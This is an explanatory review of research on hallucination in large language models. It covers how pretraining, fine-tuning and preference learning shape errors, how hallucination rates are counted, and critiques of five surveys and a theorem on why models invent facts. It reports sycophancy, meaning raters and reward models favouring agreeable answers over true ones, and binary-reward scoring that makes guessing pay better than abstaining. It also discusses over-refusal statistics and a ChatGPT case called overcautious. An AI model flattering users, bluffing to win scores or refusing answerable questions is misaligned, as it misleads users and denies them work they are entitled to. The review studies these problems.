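# Hallucination in large language models: what surveys say about its causes, and the evidence for fine-tuning and preference learning as remedies

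## What hallucination is, how language models are trained, and how errors are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers call it hallucination when the text is fluent and confident but false, or has no support in the document the user asked about. Surveys of the research commonly recommend more training as a remedy, either on good answers for the model to imitate or on people's judgements of which answers are better. To tell whether that works, one needs to know what each kind of training rewards and what a published "hallucination rate" is a percentage of, which differs between studies.

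### Two kinds of error, and some narrower definitions

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's text or instructions, or with something the model wrote earlier.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, give an example of each type of error. In the first, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, and the model answers Queen Urraca of Castile. This is a factuality error, because his mother was Dulce of Barcelona. In the second, a user asks for a summary of a passage that begins "My friend Hill and I love playing basketball", and the model writes about someone called Lucas. This is a faithfulness error, which a reader can catch by checking the passage, whereas catching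 the factuality error takes an outside source. Zhang and colleagues observe that most recent research concerns factuality errors. Much of it uses closed-book question answering, where the model has no documents or search engine and must answer from what it has stored.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues include every unverifiable statement, though they concede that many researchers would exempt something like a proposed idea for a research paper. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) treat factuality as a separate problem and define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. For example, if a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is false, because Paris has since hosted the Games, but it is not a hallucination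 under their definition. The distinction matters in practice because abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know") prevents invented content, while correcting outdated content requires new information. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia and assume that the models trained on it.

Some experiments on fine-tuning define hallucination much more narrowly. To isolate the damage done by fine-tuning, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This measure doesn't count an error if a model invented a stranger's birthday before training and invents a different one afterwards. A fall in the rate therefore suggests less forgetting, but it is little evidence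 about made-up answers in general.

### What each training stage rewards

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, training it to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. The penalty for a passage $x$ from that text is $-\log \hat p(x)$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the passage. The penalty is large when this probability is low, and training reduces the average penalty.

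The formula has no term for truth. Predicting a false sentence lowers the penalty if the sentence is common in the training text, while predicting a true sentence that nobody wrote down does not. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as optimizing plausibility, not correctness. The model still learns many true facts, because a fact such as Paris being the capital of France helps it predict text about France. Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions, as a quiz sheet would.

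Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, called demonstrations, and train the model to reproduce them, usually with the same next-token penalty. This training rewards resemblance to the demonstrations without checking whether they are true, so their accuracy depends on the care of the people who write them. Those writers also don't normally check what the particular model has stored. Every model has a knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer reliably and what it cannot, and even an accurate demonstration can fall outside it. Training on such a demonstration gives the model practice in asserting something for which it has no stored basis.

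The next stage of training is preference learning. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods train the model to produce responses that raters approve of, which favors true responses only as far as the raters checked for truth. A rater who has never heard of Afonso II, for example, can't quickly tell whether his mother was Urraca or Dulce. Developers can also use the same methods with pairs labeled by factual accuracy instead of raters' taste.

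Some reinforcement learning uses no raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and rewards the model accordingly. This checks truth, but only on questions with known answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) explains that the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a wrong answer and an admission of uncertainty get the same reward. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". Designers can fix this by giving some reward for abstention, as the method in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does.

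### Right, wrong and abstained

Most tests of short answers now sort them into right, wrong and abstained, following SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Tests differ in how they count hedged answers, so the same hedging can raise the error count on one test and the abstention count on another. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in a 2022 World Cup match. The answer is Wout Weghorst, but a response that names him and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", counts as wrong. Under the revised rules of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a response that offers several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted.

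After answers are sorted into correct, wrong and abstained, the error rate depends on the choice of denominator. If a model is asked 100 questions, gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30, its error rate is 30% of all questions but about 43% of the questions it answered.

- As a share of all questions, the hallucination rate is 30/100, or 30%. *TruthRL* (2025), which presents a training method, defines the rate this way.
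- As a share of attempted questions, it is 30/70, or 43%. Bang and colleagues use this version, and so does one of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026).
- As a share of questions that the model did not answer correctly, it is 30/60, or 50%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use this one. It estimates how often the model gives a wrong answer when it has no right one to give.

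All three are reasonable, but a model can lower them all by answering less often. The table shows the same model with only its abstention rate changed.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 43% | 50% | 10 |
| Withholds half its answers at random | 20 | 15 | 65 | 15% | 43% | 19% | 5 |
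| Withholds 20 answers, 15 of them wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 | 15% | 30% | 23% | 20 |
| Answers one easy question | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The second row shows how these rates can mislead. This model has learned nothing about which of its answers are wrong, yet two of its three hallucination rates have at least halved. Withholding answers lowers the attempted-only rate only when those answers are worse than average, but the last row shows that this rate can mislead too. All three rates mean little without accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

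Real models show the same effect. Bang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama got 48% of the questions it attempted wrong, and GPT-4o got 45% wrong. But Llama declined to answer 83% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 4%. Recalculating from their figures over all questions gives an error rate of about 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o, roughly a fivefold difference. Llama answered only 9% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

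Accuracy alone misleads in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest, so a leaderboard sorted by accuracy would rank it below o4-mini despite its much lower error rate.

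A single score can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then has an expected score of $q - L(1-q)$, so answering beats abstaining only when $q > L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The last column of the table uses a penalty of 1. The third row stands out there, as the only model whose extra abstentions fell mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Jackson and colleagues use the same penalty in their main index. They acknowledge the odd result that a model that never answered would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

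### Calibration and over-refusal

To abstain well, a model needs a usable measure of its own confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

Wei and colleagues measured calibration on SimpleQA by asking each model to state its confidence as a percentage, which the models consistently overstated. They also asked each question 100 times and treated the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. OpenAI's o1-preview was fairly well calibrated by that measure, with frequency and accuracy roughly equal. So how often a model repeats an answer can indicate its uncertainty more accurately than the percentage it states.

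Good calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. A model that is right 40% of the time and gives every answer 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold, because it is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Over-refusal, the opposite of bluffing, is when a model abstains on a question it could have answered correctly. It is hard to measure because an abstention doesn't show what the model would have answered. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* therefore tests short questions in two settings, one that allows abstention and one that forces an answer. Bang and colleagues instead count every refusal on their Wikipedia questions as a "false refusal", reasoning that the answer was in the training data. This is probably an overcount, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions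 it attempted and would surely have missed many of the ones it declined.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, and a single mark for the whole is too crude. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed the standard alternative in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information apiece, and a second group checked every fact against the English Wikipedia. For an answer $y$ with a set of atomic facts $A_y$, the score is

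$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that Wikipedia supports}}{|A_y|}$$

and a system's FActScore is the average over the prompts it responded to. ChatGPT, in its 2023 version, produced about 35 facts per biography and scored 58%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The score measures whether a chosen source supports a claim, which is close to measuring whether the claim is true but not the same. One system wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, and the claim counted against it because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention any donations. The score also measures only precision. It leaves abstentions out of the average (ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts), and a model that writes three safe sentences can score higher than one that writes a full biography with a few errors.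 Every fact has equal weight, so a wrong profession lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong award date.

Later methods address some of these problems. SAFE, a successor to FActScore, also measures recall by comparing the number of supported claims with a target number $K$, so that short answers score lower. Bang and colleagues adopt this measure with $K = 32$. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, then has a precision of 80% but a recall of only 50%, and the harmonic mean of the two is about 62%. Including recall can change how models rank. On Bang and colleagues' long-answer test, Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (65% against 57%) but a lower combined score. They also follow VeriScore, another successor to FActScore, in extracting only verifiable claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore that keeps the original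 two steps, extraction and checking.

### The judge's own mistakes

Human checking in the FActScore study cost about $4 per biography, so nearly everyone now uses another language model to do the checking. That model also makes mistakes, and for long answers it can make them both when splitting the text into claims and when checking those claims. Min and colleagues report that their automatic score came within 2% of the human score. This is reassuring for comparisons between systems but less so for single claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average.

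Published error rates for automatic graders appear small on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. In a separate check, they had a person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, although 15 of those were right. Those 15 mistakes were only 1.5% of all the answers, but more than a quarter of the recorded errors. Kalai and colleagues warn that a grading model may also occasionally accept a confident wrong answer.

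Judge errors distort the measured hallucination rate more as models improve. The judge in *HalluLens* correctly decided whether an answer was right in 95.6% of cases. If it misjudged right and wrong answers equally often, a model that erred on 50% of its answers would still have a measured rate of 50%, but one that erred on 5% would have a measured rate of about 9%. Almost half of the second model's apparent hallucinations would be the judge's errors.

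## What the literature surveys conclude and what evidence they rest on

Five large surveys, written between 2023 and 2026, cover much of the research on hallucination. Huang and colleagues posted theirs in 2023 and later published it in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*. Zhang and colleagues started theirs in 2023 and kept revising it until 2025. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. Alansari and Luqman (2025) trace its causes through six stages of development in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) compare remedies by their published results in *Hallucinations in LLMs*.

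All five surveys attribute some hallucinations to supervised fine-tuning, and all but Lamba and colleagues' also attribute some to RLHF. All five also describe further training of some kind as a remedy. These positions are compatible, since better training data can repair damage done by bad data, but the surveys contain surprisingly little evidence of how much further training reduces hallucination.

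### Types and causes

Most of the surveys divide hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness errors, as Huang and colleagues do. Alansari and Luqman adopt the same division, and Li and colleagues add internal contradictions as a third type. Zhang and colleagues also treat contradictions separately. In their example, a user asks about the NBA commissioner, and the model first describes Adam Silver but later calls him Stern, the name of the previous commissioner.

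Li and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than the others do. Their formal definition covers any response to a query $q$ that lies outside $F(q)$, the set of acceptable responses. An abstention is therefore a hallucination unless $F(q)$ includes "I don't know", whereas tests such as SimpleQA count abstentions separately. Li and colleagues also use the term "procedural hallucination" for true statements that a model reached through faulty reasoning or without support in its training data. This includes lucky guesses, which a test can't detect by comparing answers with a reference.

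The surveys broadly agree that hallucination can originate in the data, in training, or at inference, when the finished model produces text. The data contain falsehoods that the model learns, such as the belief that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. The data also have gaps, and Huang and colleagues list rare facts, recent facts and copyrighted material. Their example of an error about a rare fact is a model that attributes phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, to the hemoglobin gene, when mutations in the PAH gene cause it.

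When surveys trace hallucination to pretraining, they usually suspect exposure bias. During training the model always predicts the next token of genuine text, but in use it continues from its own output, so a mistake early in an answer can lead to more. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models stuck to early mistakes even when they could identify them as wrong.

Many researchers suspect that choosing tokens at random during inference contributes to hallucination, but the surveys contradict each other. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls the randomness. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so values of $T$ below 1 favor the most likely tokens. Huang and colleagues say that a higher temperature increases hallucination, and Alansari and Luqman also blame randomness. Lamba and colleagues blame low temperatures,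 arguing that the model then picks its most likely token even when that token is wrong.

Lowering the sampling temperature can make errors either less or more likely. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leading word to 69%, which helps if that word is right and hurts if it isn't. The evidence the surveys cite favors less randomness, though. Zhang and colleagues report that always taking the likeliest token did better than random sampling on several benchmarks. Lamba and colleagues rely on a well-known paper about why text generated from the likeliest tokens is dull and repetitive, which is a different problem from whether it is true.

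### Supervised fine-tuning as a cause

Huang and colleagues give two main reasons why supervised fine-tuning may cause hallucination: some demonstrations contain knowledge the model lacks, and traditional fine-tuning requires an answer to every question, so the model isn't trained to decline. They also report that instructions led to more hallucinated responses when they mainly taught a format or were overly complex and diverse.

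Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as behavior cloning, which means imitating a demonstrator without learning the purpose behind the behavior. The model copies a confident way of answering and uses it on questions beyond its knowledge. Alansari and Luqman warn that a model trained on a single specialty may overfit to it, then attempt questions outside it anyway. Li and colleagues mention catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages what the model had already learned.

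The five surveys that blame fine-tuning share sources, so their agreement amounts to far fewer than five independent findings. Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all cite the same 2024 experiment, in which Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts that were new to it. For the general argument, Zhang and colleagues cite a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and an essay by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg. Alansari and Luqman claim that training can demand more than a model's abilities allow, and they support this by citing the survey by Huang and colleagues.

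### Training as a remedy

The table shows what each survey says for and against the two kinds of training.

| Survey | SFT as a cause | SFT as a remedy | RLHF as a cause | RLHF as a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | New facts, no practice in declining | Synthetic examples that discourage agreeing with the user | Raters favor agreeable answers over true ones | Better human judgments |
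| Zhang and colleagues | Confident imitation beyond the knowledge boundary | Careful choice of data; "I don't know" examples, with reservations | Raters favor agreeable answers over true ones | Preferred, with a risk of overcaution |
| Li and colleagues | Overconfidence, forgetting | Better adherence to instructions | Overconfidence | Better adherence to instructions |
| Alansari and Luqman | Narrow data, demands beyond the model's abilities | One part of a combination | Rewards confidence and coherence over accuracy | Better match with what people want |
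| Lamba and colleagues | Small or poorly matched data | Accurate data from the relevant field | Not listed | Rewards for accurate answers |

For supervised fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues put most weight on data quality. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, too many for people to check, but fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and one carefully written set has only 1,000 examples. They report that models fine-tuned on selected data score higher on truthfulness tests than models fine-tuned on less selective data. They also inspected some widely used machine-written data, including the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca set, and found a considerable number of hallucinated answers. They call this inspection preliminary and give no count, but it is a useful warning because a model trained on such examples imitates another model's mistakes.

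Huang and colleagues mainly discuss repairs to RLHF. They attribute its harm to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give people the answers they want to hear, and suggest combining several people's preferences or having a language model help raters spot flaws. Another repair, applied at inference, compares the model's internal activity on sycophantic and non-sycophantic prompts, averages the difference, and subtracts it while the model is answering. These repairs may reduce sycophancy, but they don't help a model detect which facts it lacks. Huang and colleagues concede that little research addresses the mismatch between the knowledge fine-tuning data require and the knowledge a model has, though they present it as a main cause of hallucination.

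Li and colleagues give the most specific account of how training can both help and harm. They think supervised fine-tuning and RLHF reduce faithfulness errors, because the model gets better at following instructions, but also make it overconfident, which may increase factuality errors. If they are right, a study that measures only one type of error could show improvement while the other type increases. But they are not consistent about this, since elsewhere in the survey they write that RLHF markedly reduces misleading outputs.

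They also argue that no remedy can remove hallucination entirely, drawing on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and on Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Even if that argument holds, it doesn't establish how often errors must occur, so a remedy could still halve them.

Lamba and colleagues are the most favorable to RLHF, which they never list as a cause of hallucination. They cite a leading paper on sycophancy, but as support for a point about social bias in training data. They also classify supervised fine-tuning as prevention, although they define prevention as what developers do before or during pretraining and mitigation as what they do afterward.

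### The dispute over "I don't know" examples

One way to discourage bluffing is to add responses such as "Sorry, I don't know" to the fine-tuning data for the model to imitate. Zhang and colleagues call this honesty-oriented SFT. They observed that models trained this way could learn to refuse certain questions, which helped reduce hallucination, but they have two objections to the method.

One objection is that the habit of declining to answer generalizes poorly to questions unlike the training examples. A model that has learned to decline questions about obscure films might still invent the terms of an obscure treaty. Zhang and colleagues cite no experiment for this empirical claim.

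They also object that annotators can't see which facts the model has stored. Someone who can't name the mother of Afonso II may write "I don't know" even though the model has the answer stored, and may write a full answer about the village they grew up in, which the model has no information about. The examples then reflect gaps in the annotators' knowledge, and the model learns to abstain on the wrong questions.

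This is a good objection to examples that people write from their own judgment, but developers can also base examples on the model's answers. They can ask the model each question several times, compare its answers with the correct one, and use "I don't know" only where the model usually fails. The examples then reflect what the model does and doesn't know, at least for questions the developers have answers to.

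Zhang and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning, and base their version on Schulman's proposal to vary the reward with both correctness and confidence. The model writes its own answers and is rewarded based on them, so no annotator has to guess what it knows. Zhang and colleagues expect the model to explore the limits of its own knowledge, generalize better to unfamiliar questions, and need less human labeling.

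How well reinforcement learning for honesty works depends on where the reward comes from. Verifiable rewards depend on what the model gets right, but a reward model trained on human preferences brings back the annotators' problem, because raters also have gaps in their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues discuss their proposal under RLHF without distinguishing between these two kinds of reward. They also cite no trial that compares both kinds of honesty training on the same model, so their preference is best read as a prediction.

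Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can make a model overcautious. Their example is a July 2023 conversation with ChatGPT about the film *The Only Thing*, also known as *Four Flaming Days*. ChatGPT was asked to introduce the film and described a drama about a young woman named Emily who returns to her hometown during a crisis. When asked for the film's genre, it replied that it was not aware of any such film. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT refused to give an answer it already had.

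*The Only Thing* is a 1925 silent romance about a princess, so ChatGPT had almost certainly made up Emily and her hometown. It therefore seems more likely that ChatGPT was reasonable to abstain but should have done so one question earlier.

### How the surveys chose their papers

A systematic review states where its authors searched, what they searched for and why they rejected papers, so that readers can look for gaps. Only Lamba and colleagues come close. They searched four databases, including IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, for work published from 2020 to 2025, and found 157 candidates. They screened titles and abstracts, which left 112. They removed 7 duplicates, 5 papers because of their language and 58 because they couldn't get the full text. They assessed the remaining 42 in full and kept 30.

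The 58 missing texts are a serious gap, since they are just over half of the 112 papers that looked relevant and almost twice the final 30. The number is puzzling because researchers in this field usually post their papers online for free. Lamba and colleagues don't list the missing papers, so nobody can check whether they would have changed the conclusions.

It is also hard to tell which 30 papers they kept. Their reference list has 138 entries and doesn't mark the selected ones, and their tables of causes and remedies together cite 31 papers. Two of those date from 2017, before the search period began. The authors say they recorded the strength of the evidence for each paper, but none of their tables has a column for it.

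Zhang and colleagues say they chose papers with novel insights, robust experimental results or reliable evaluation methods, and favored recent ones. These criteria are sensible for a guide to the field, but they probably favor remedies that worked, because a study that found no improvement is less likely to seem novel or robust. The surveys by Huang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Alansari and Luqman do not describe a search procedure.

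The surveys' accounts of one another are also unreliable. Each of the three newer surveys has a table comparing it with earlier ones, and in each table only the new survey gets full marks. Lamba and colleagues omit Huang and colleagues' survey from their table. They also give Zhang and colleagues no credit for covering prevention, although that survey has a section on cleaning pretraining data, which is prevention by Lamba and colleagues' own definition.

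### Checking claims against their sources

The most impressive figure for reinforcement learning in these surveys concerns GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues write that OpenAI used synthetic hallucination data to train GPT-4's reward model, and that the resulting training raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30% to 60%. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. (They pass through the digestive system.)

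OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 reports accuracy of around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version, and credits the gain to OpenAI's measures against hallucination as a group. One of these used real ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. Another used synthetic data to address a different problem, in which the model departs from a text the user has supplied. OpenAI published no comparison that removed one measure at a time, so the doubling can't be attributed to the synthetic data alone.

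The choice of test also limits what the gain can show. A model can learn to reject popular myths without getting better at recognizing when it doesn't know an obscure fact. The question about watermelon seeds has a well-documented answer, so a model may improve on such questions by choosing better among information it has already stored.

Lamba and colleagues give much weaker evidence for RLHF. Their table of mitigation techniques has a numerical result for every entry except RLHF, one of eleven. For RLHF, it lists an improvement in preference win rate, marked "qualitative", but no figure for hallucination. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's response to another's, and judges can prefer a false answer.

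For that entry, Lamba and colleagues cite *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. It is an important early paper on the method, but its experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. They included no language model, so the paper can't support a claim about hallucination. Lamba and colleagues also write that RLHF in large deployed systems has had "a significant positive effect in gaining user confidence". Greater confidence would be a problem if the answers had not also become more accurate.

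Lamba and colleagues also recommend RLAIF, a variant in which a language model, rather than people, supplies the preferences. The table lists a win rate of 71% and a harmlessness rate of 88% for it. Neither measures accuracy, since a false response can still be preferred and harmless. They nonetheless write that the method leads more quickly to factual consistency, while warning that the model giving feedback may pass on its own biases and hallucinations.

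Their figure for fine-tuning at least comes from a test of truthfulness. They report a rise on TruthfulQA from 50.18 to 64.14, citing Meta's paper on Llama 2, a family of open models. In that paper, the first score is for the largest base model and the second is for its chat version. But Meta trained the chat version with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF, so the 14-point gain is the combined effect of both. Lamba and colleagues cite the same paper in their discussion of RLHF, so readers could easily mistake one result for separate evidence for each remedy.

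One of Lamba and colleagues' claims about harm may be true, but the paper they cite doesn't support it. They write that LLaMA models fine-tuned on small legal collections sometimes invented legal sources, and attribute this to "Huang et al." The reference is to *Transformer-Patcher*, which presents a way to correct a model's individual mistakes by adding neurons. *Transformer-Patcher* was posted in January 2023, a month before Meta released LLaMA. Lamba and colleagues may have meant the technical report on Lawyer LLaMA, whose first author is also called Huang.

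The surveys describe the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues differently. Huang and colleagues emphasize that models struggle to learn new facts through fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues emphasize that models do learn them eventually and hallucinate more as a result. Both descriptions are fair. Li and colleagues write that models acquire new knowledge more slowly than they forget established facts, but Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned unfamiliar examples more slowly than familiar ones, which is a different comparison.

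Some of the other errors in Lamba and colleagues are probably numbering slips, such as the citation of a fact-checking tool in their entry on steering a model's internal activity. Others affect the evidence for their claims. For adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately misleading inputs, they report 89.3% accuracy, but the figure comes from an image-recognition experiment. They also cite a paper on converting text to speech as evidence that the architecture of language models causes hallucination.

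A more important omission from Lamba and colleagues' remedies is fine-tuning models to abstain when they don't know the answer. They cite two papers that do this, *R-Tuning* and *Alignment for Honesty*, but only when they discuss fine-tuning as a cause of hallucination. A reader who relied on their tables would not learn that researchers had tried this method, which Zhang and colleagues criticize.

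### No survey pools the results

None of the five surveys pools effect sizes, which measure the difference a treatment makes on a scale comparable across studies. A meta-analysis averages these effect sizes, usually giving more weight to more precise studies, and checks how much the results vary. Without a meta-analysis, a survey can show that a remedy worked in particular studies, but not how much improvement to expect or how often it fails.

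The published results would be hard to pool. The two tables of remedies in Lamba and colleagues have 21 entries, none with a margin of error, and the outcomes include exact matches with a reference answer, calibration error, success at writing small programs and expert satisfaction. The entry most relevant to supervised fine-tuning is a method of filtering instruction data, which raised FActScore by 8.6 points. The table doesn't give the number of claims or abstentions, so the gain is hard to interpret.

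The same lack of comparable trials weakens the case for combining methods, the surveys' most common advice. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single approach completely prevents hallucination, and that the most promising systems combine prompting or step-by-step reasoning with document retrieval and further training. One system they describe, RAG-HAT, starts with answers that a model wrote using retrieved documents. A second model detects hallucinations in them, GPT-4 rewrites the faulty answers, and DPO training then uses pairs of original and corrected versions. Alansari and Luqman report that this reduced hallucination, but they don't say by how much, or how much of the improvement came from DPO. Measuring DPO's contribution would require testing the same model with the same documents but without the DPO training.

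## Mathematical arguments for why models make things up

Most causes that surveys list are faults in the data or the training, such as false statements in the text a model learns from. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that a base model should make some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. They also argue that later training fails to remove these errors because most tests reward guessing. A revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, keeps the main theorems and adds an experiment.

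### From judging statements to writing them

The proof connects writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. A model that wrote only valid text would have to distinguish valid text from errors, at least implicitly. If it is impossible to judge whether a certain kind of statement is true, a model that makes such statements should get some of them wrong.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all plausible texts, which divides into errors $\mathcal{E}$ and valid texts $\mathcal{V}$. The training text is a finite sample from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$. The base model generates text from its own distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate $\text{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E})$ is the probability that it generates an error.

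Kalai and colleagues then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from $p$, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. The language model serves as the classifier, labeling a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and as an error otherwise, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Its misclassification rate is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Labeling everything an error gets half the items wrong, so a classifier with a 50% misclassification rate has learned nothing useful.

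The theorem is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for most facts because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts the classifier labels valid, then $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, the gap between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

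The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **Accepting an error.** The model must give this text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but the text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- **Rejecting a valid text.** Suppose the rejected valid texts have a total probability of $b$ under $p$, which makes them $b/2$ of the test. The model must give the texts below the threshold a total probability of at least $b - \delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this can belong to valid texts, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest belongs to errors.

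Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Its misclassification rate is 50% and $\delta$ is 0, so the theorem gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

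The training distribution always gives a date. Now suppose the model always writes "I don't know", which counts as valid. It never makes an error, but it puts all its probability on a text that never occurs in the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 1 and the minimum error rate falls to zero. A model can therefore avoid errors on unlearnable facts by being miscalibrated. Miscalibration alone isn't enough, though, since a model that always gives the same wrong date also has a $\delta$ of 1.

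Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the pretraining penalty changes when the probabilities of all the texts in $\mathcal{T}$ are multiplied by a common factor and everything is rescaled to add up to 1. If $\delta$ isn't zero, training can still lower the penalty with a small adjustment in one direction, provided the model is flexible enough to make it.

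OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) reproduces these results but points out that its proof concerns the calibration of text the model generates, which differs from calibration on multiple-choice questions.

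### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is useful only with an estimate of how hard the facts are to judge. Kalai and Vempala had already found such an estimate for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. In their example, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that wasn't trained on text about that lunch can't work out what Wilkins ate, but it can easily write a plausible sentence about it.

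One argument uses a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20/100, or 20%. This works because a butterfly picked at random from the 100 has exactly a 20% chance of belonging to a species missing from the other 99. The next catch is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 100 butterflies instead of 99.

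The share of training examples whose fact appears only once is an estimate of how often a new example would involve a fact the model has never seen. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at about this rate, under simplifying assumptions. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that all these facts are true, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen claim is far more likely to be true than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of their bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and that a further assumption fixes this.

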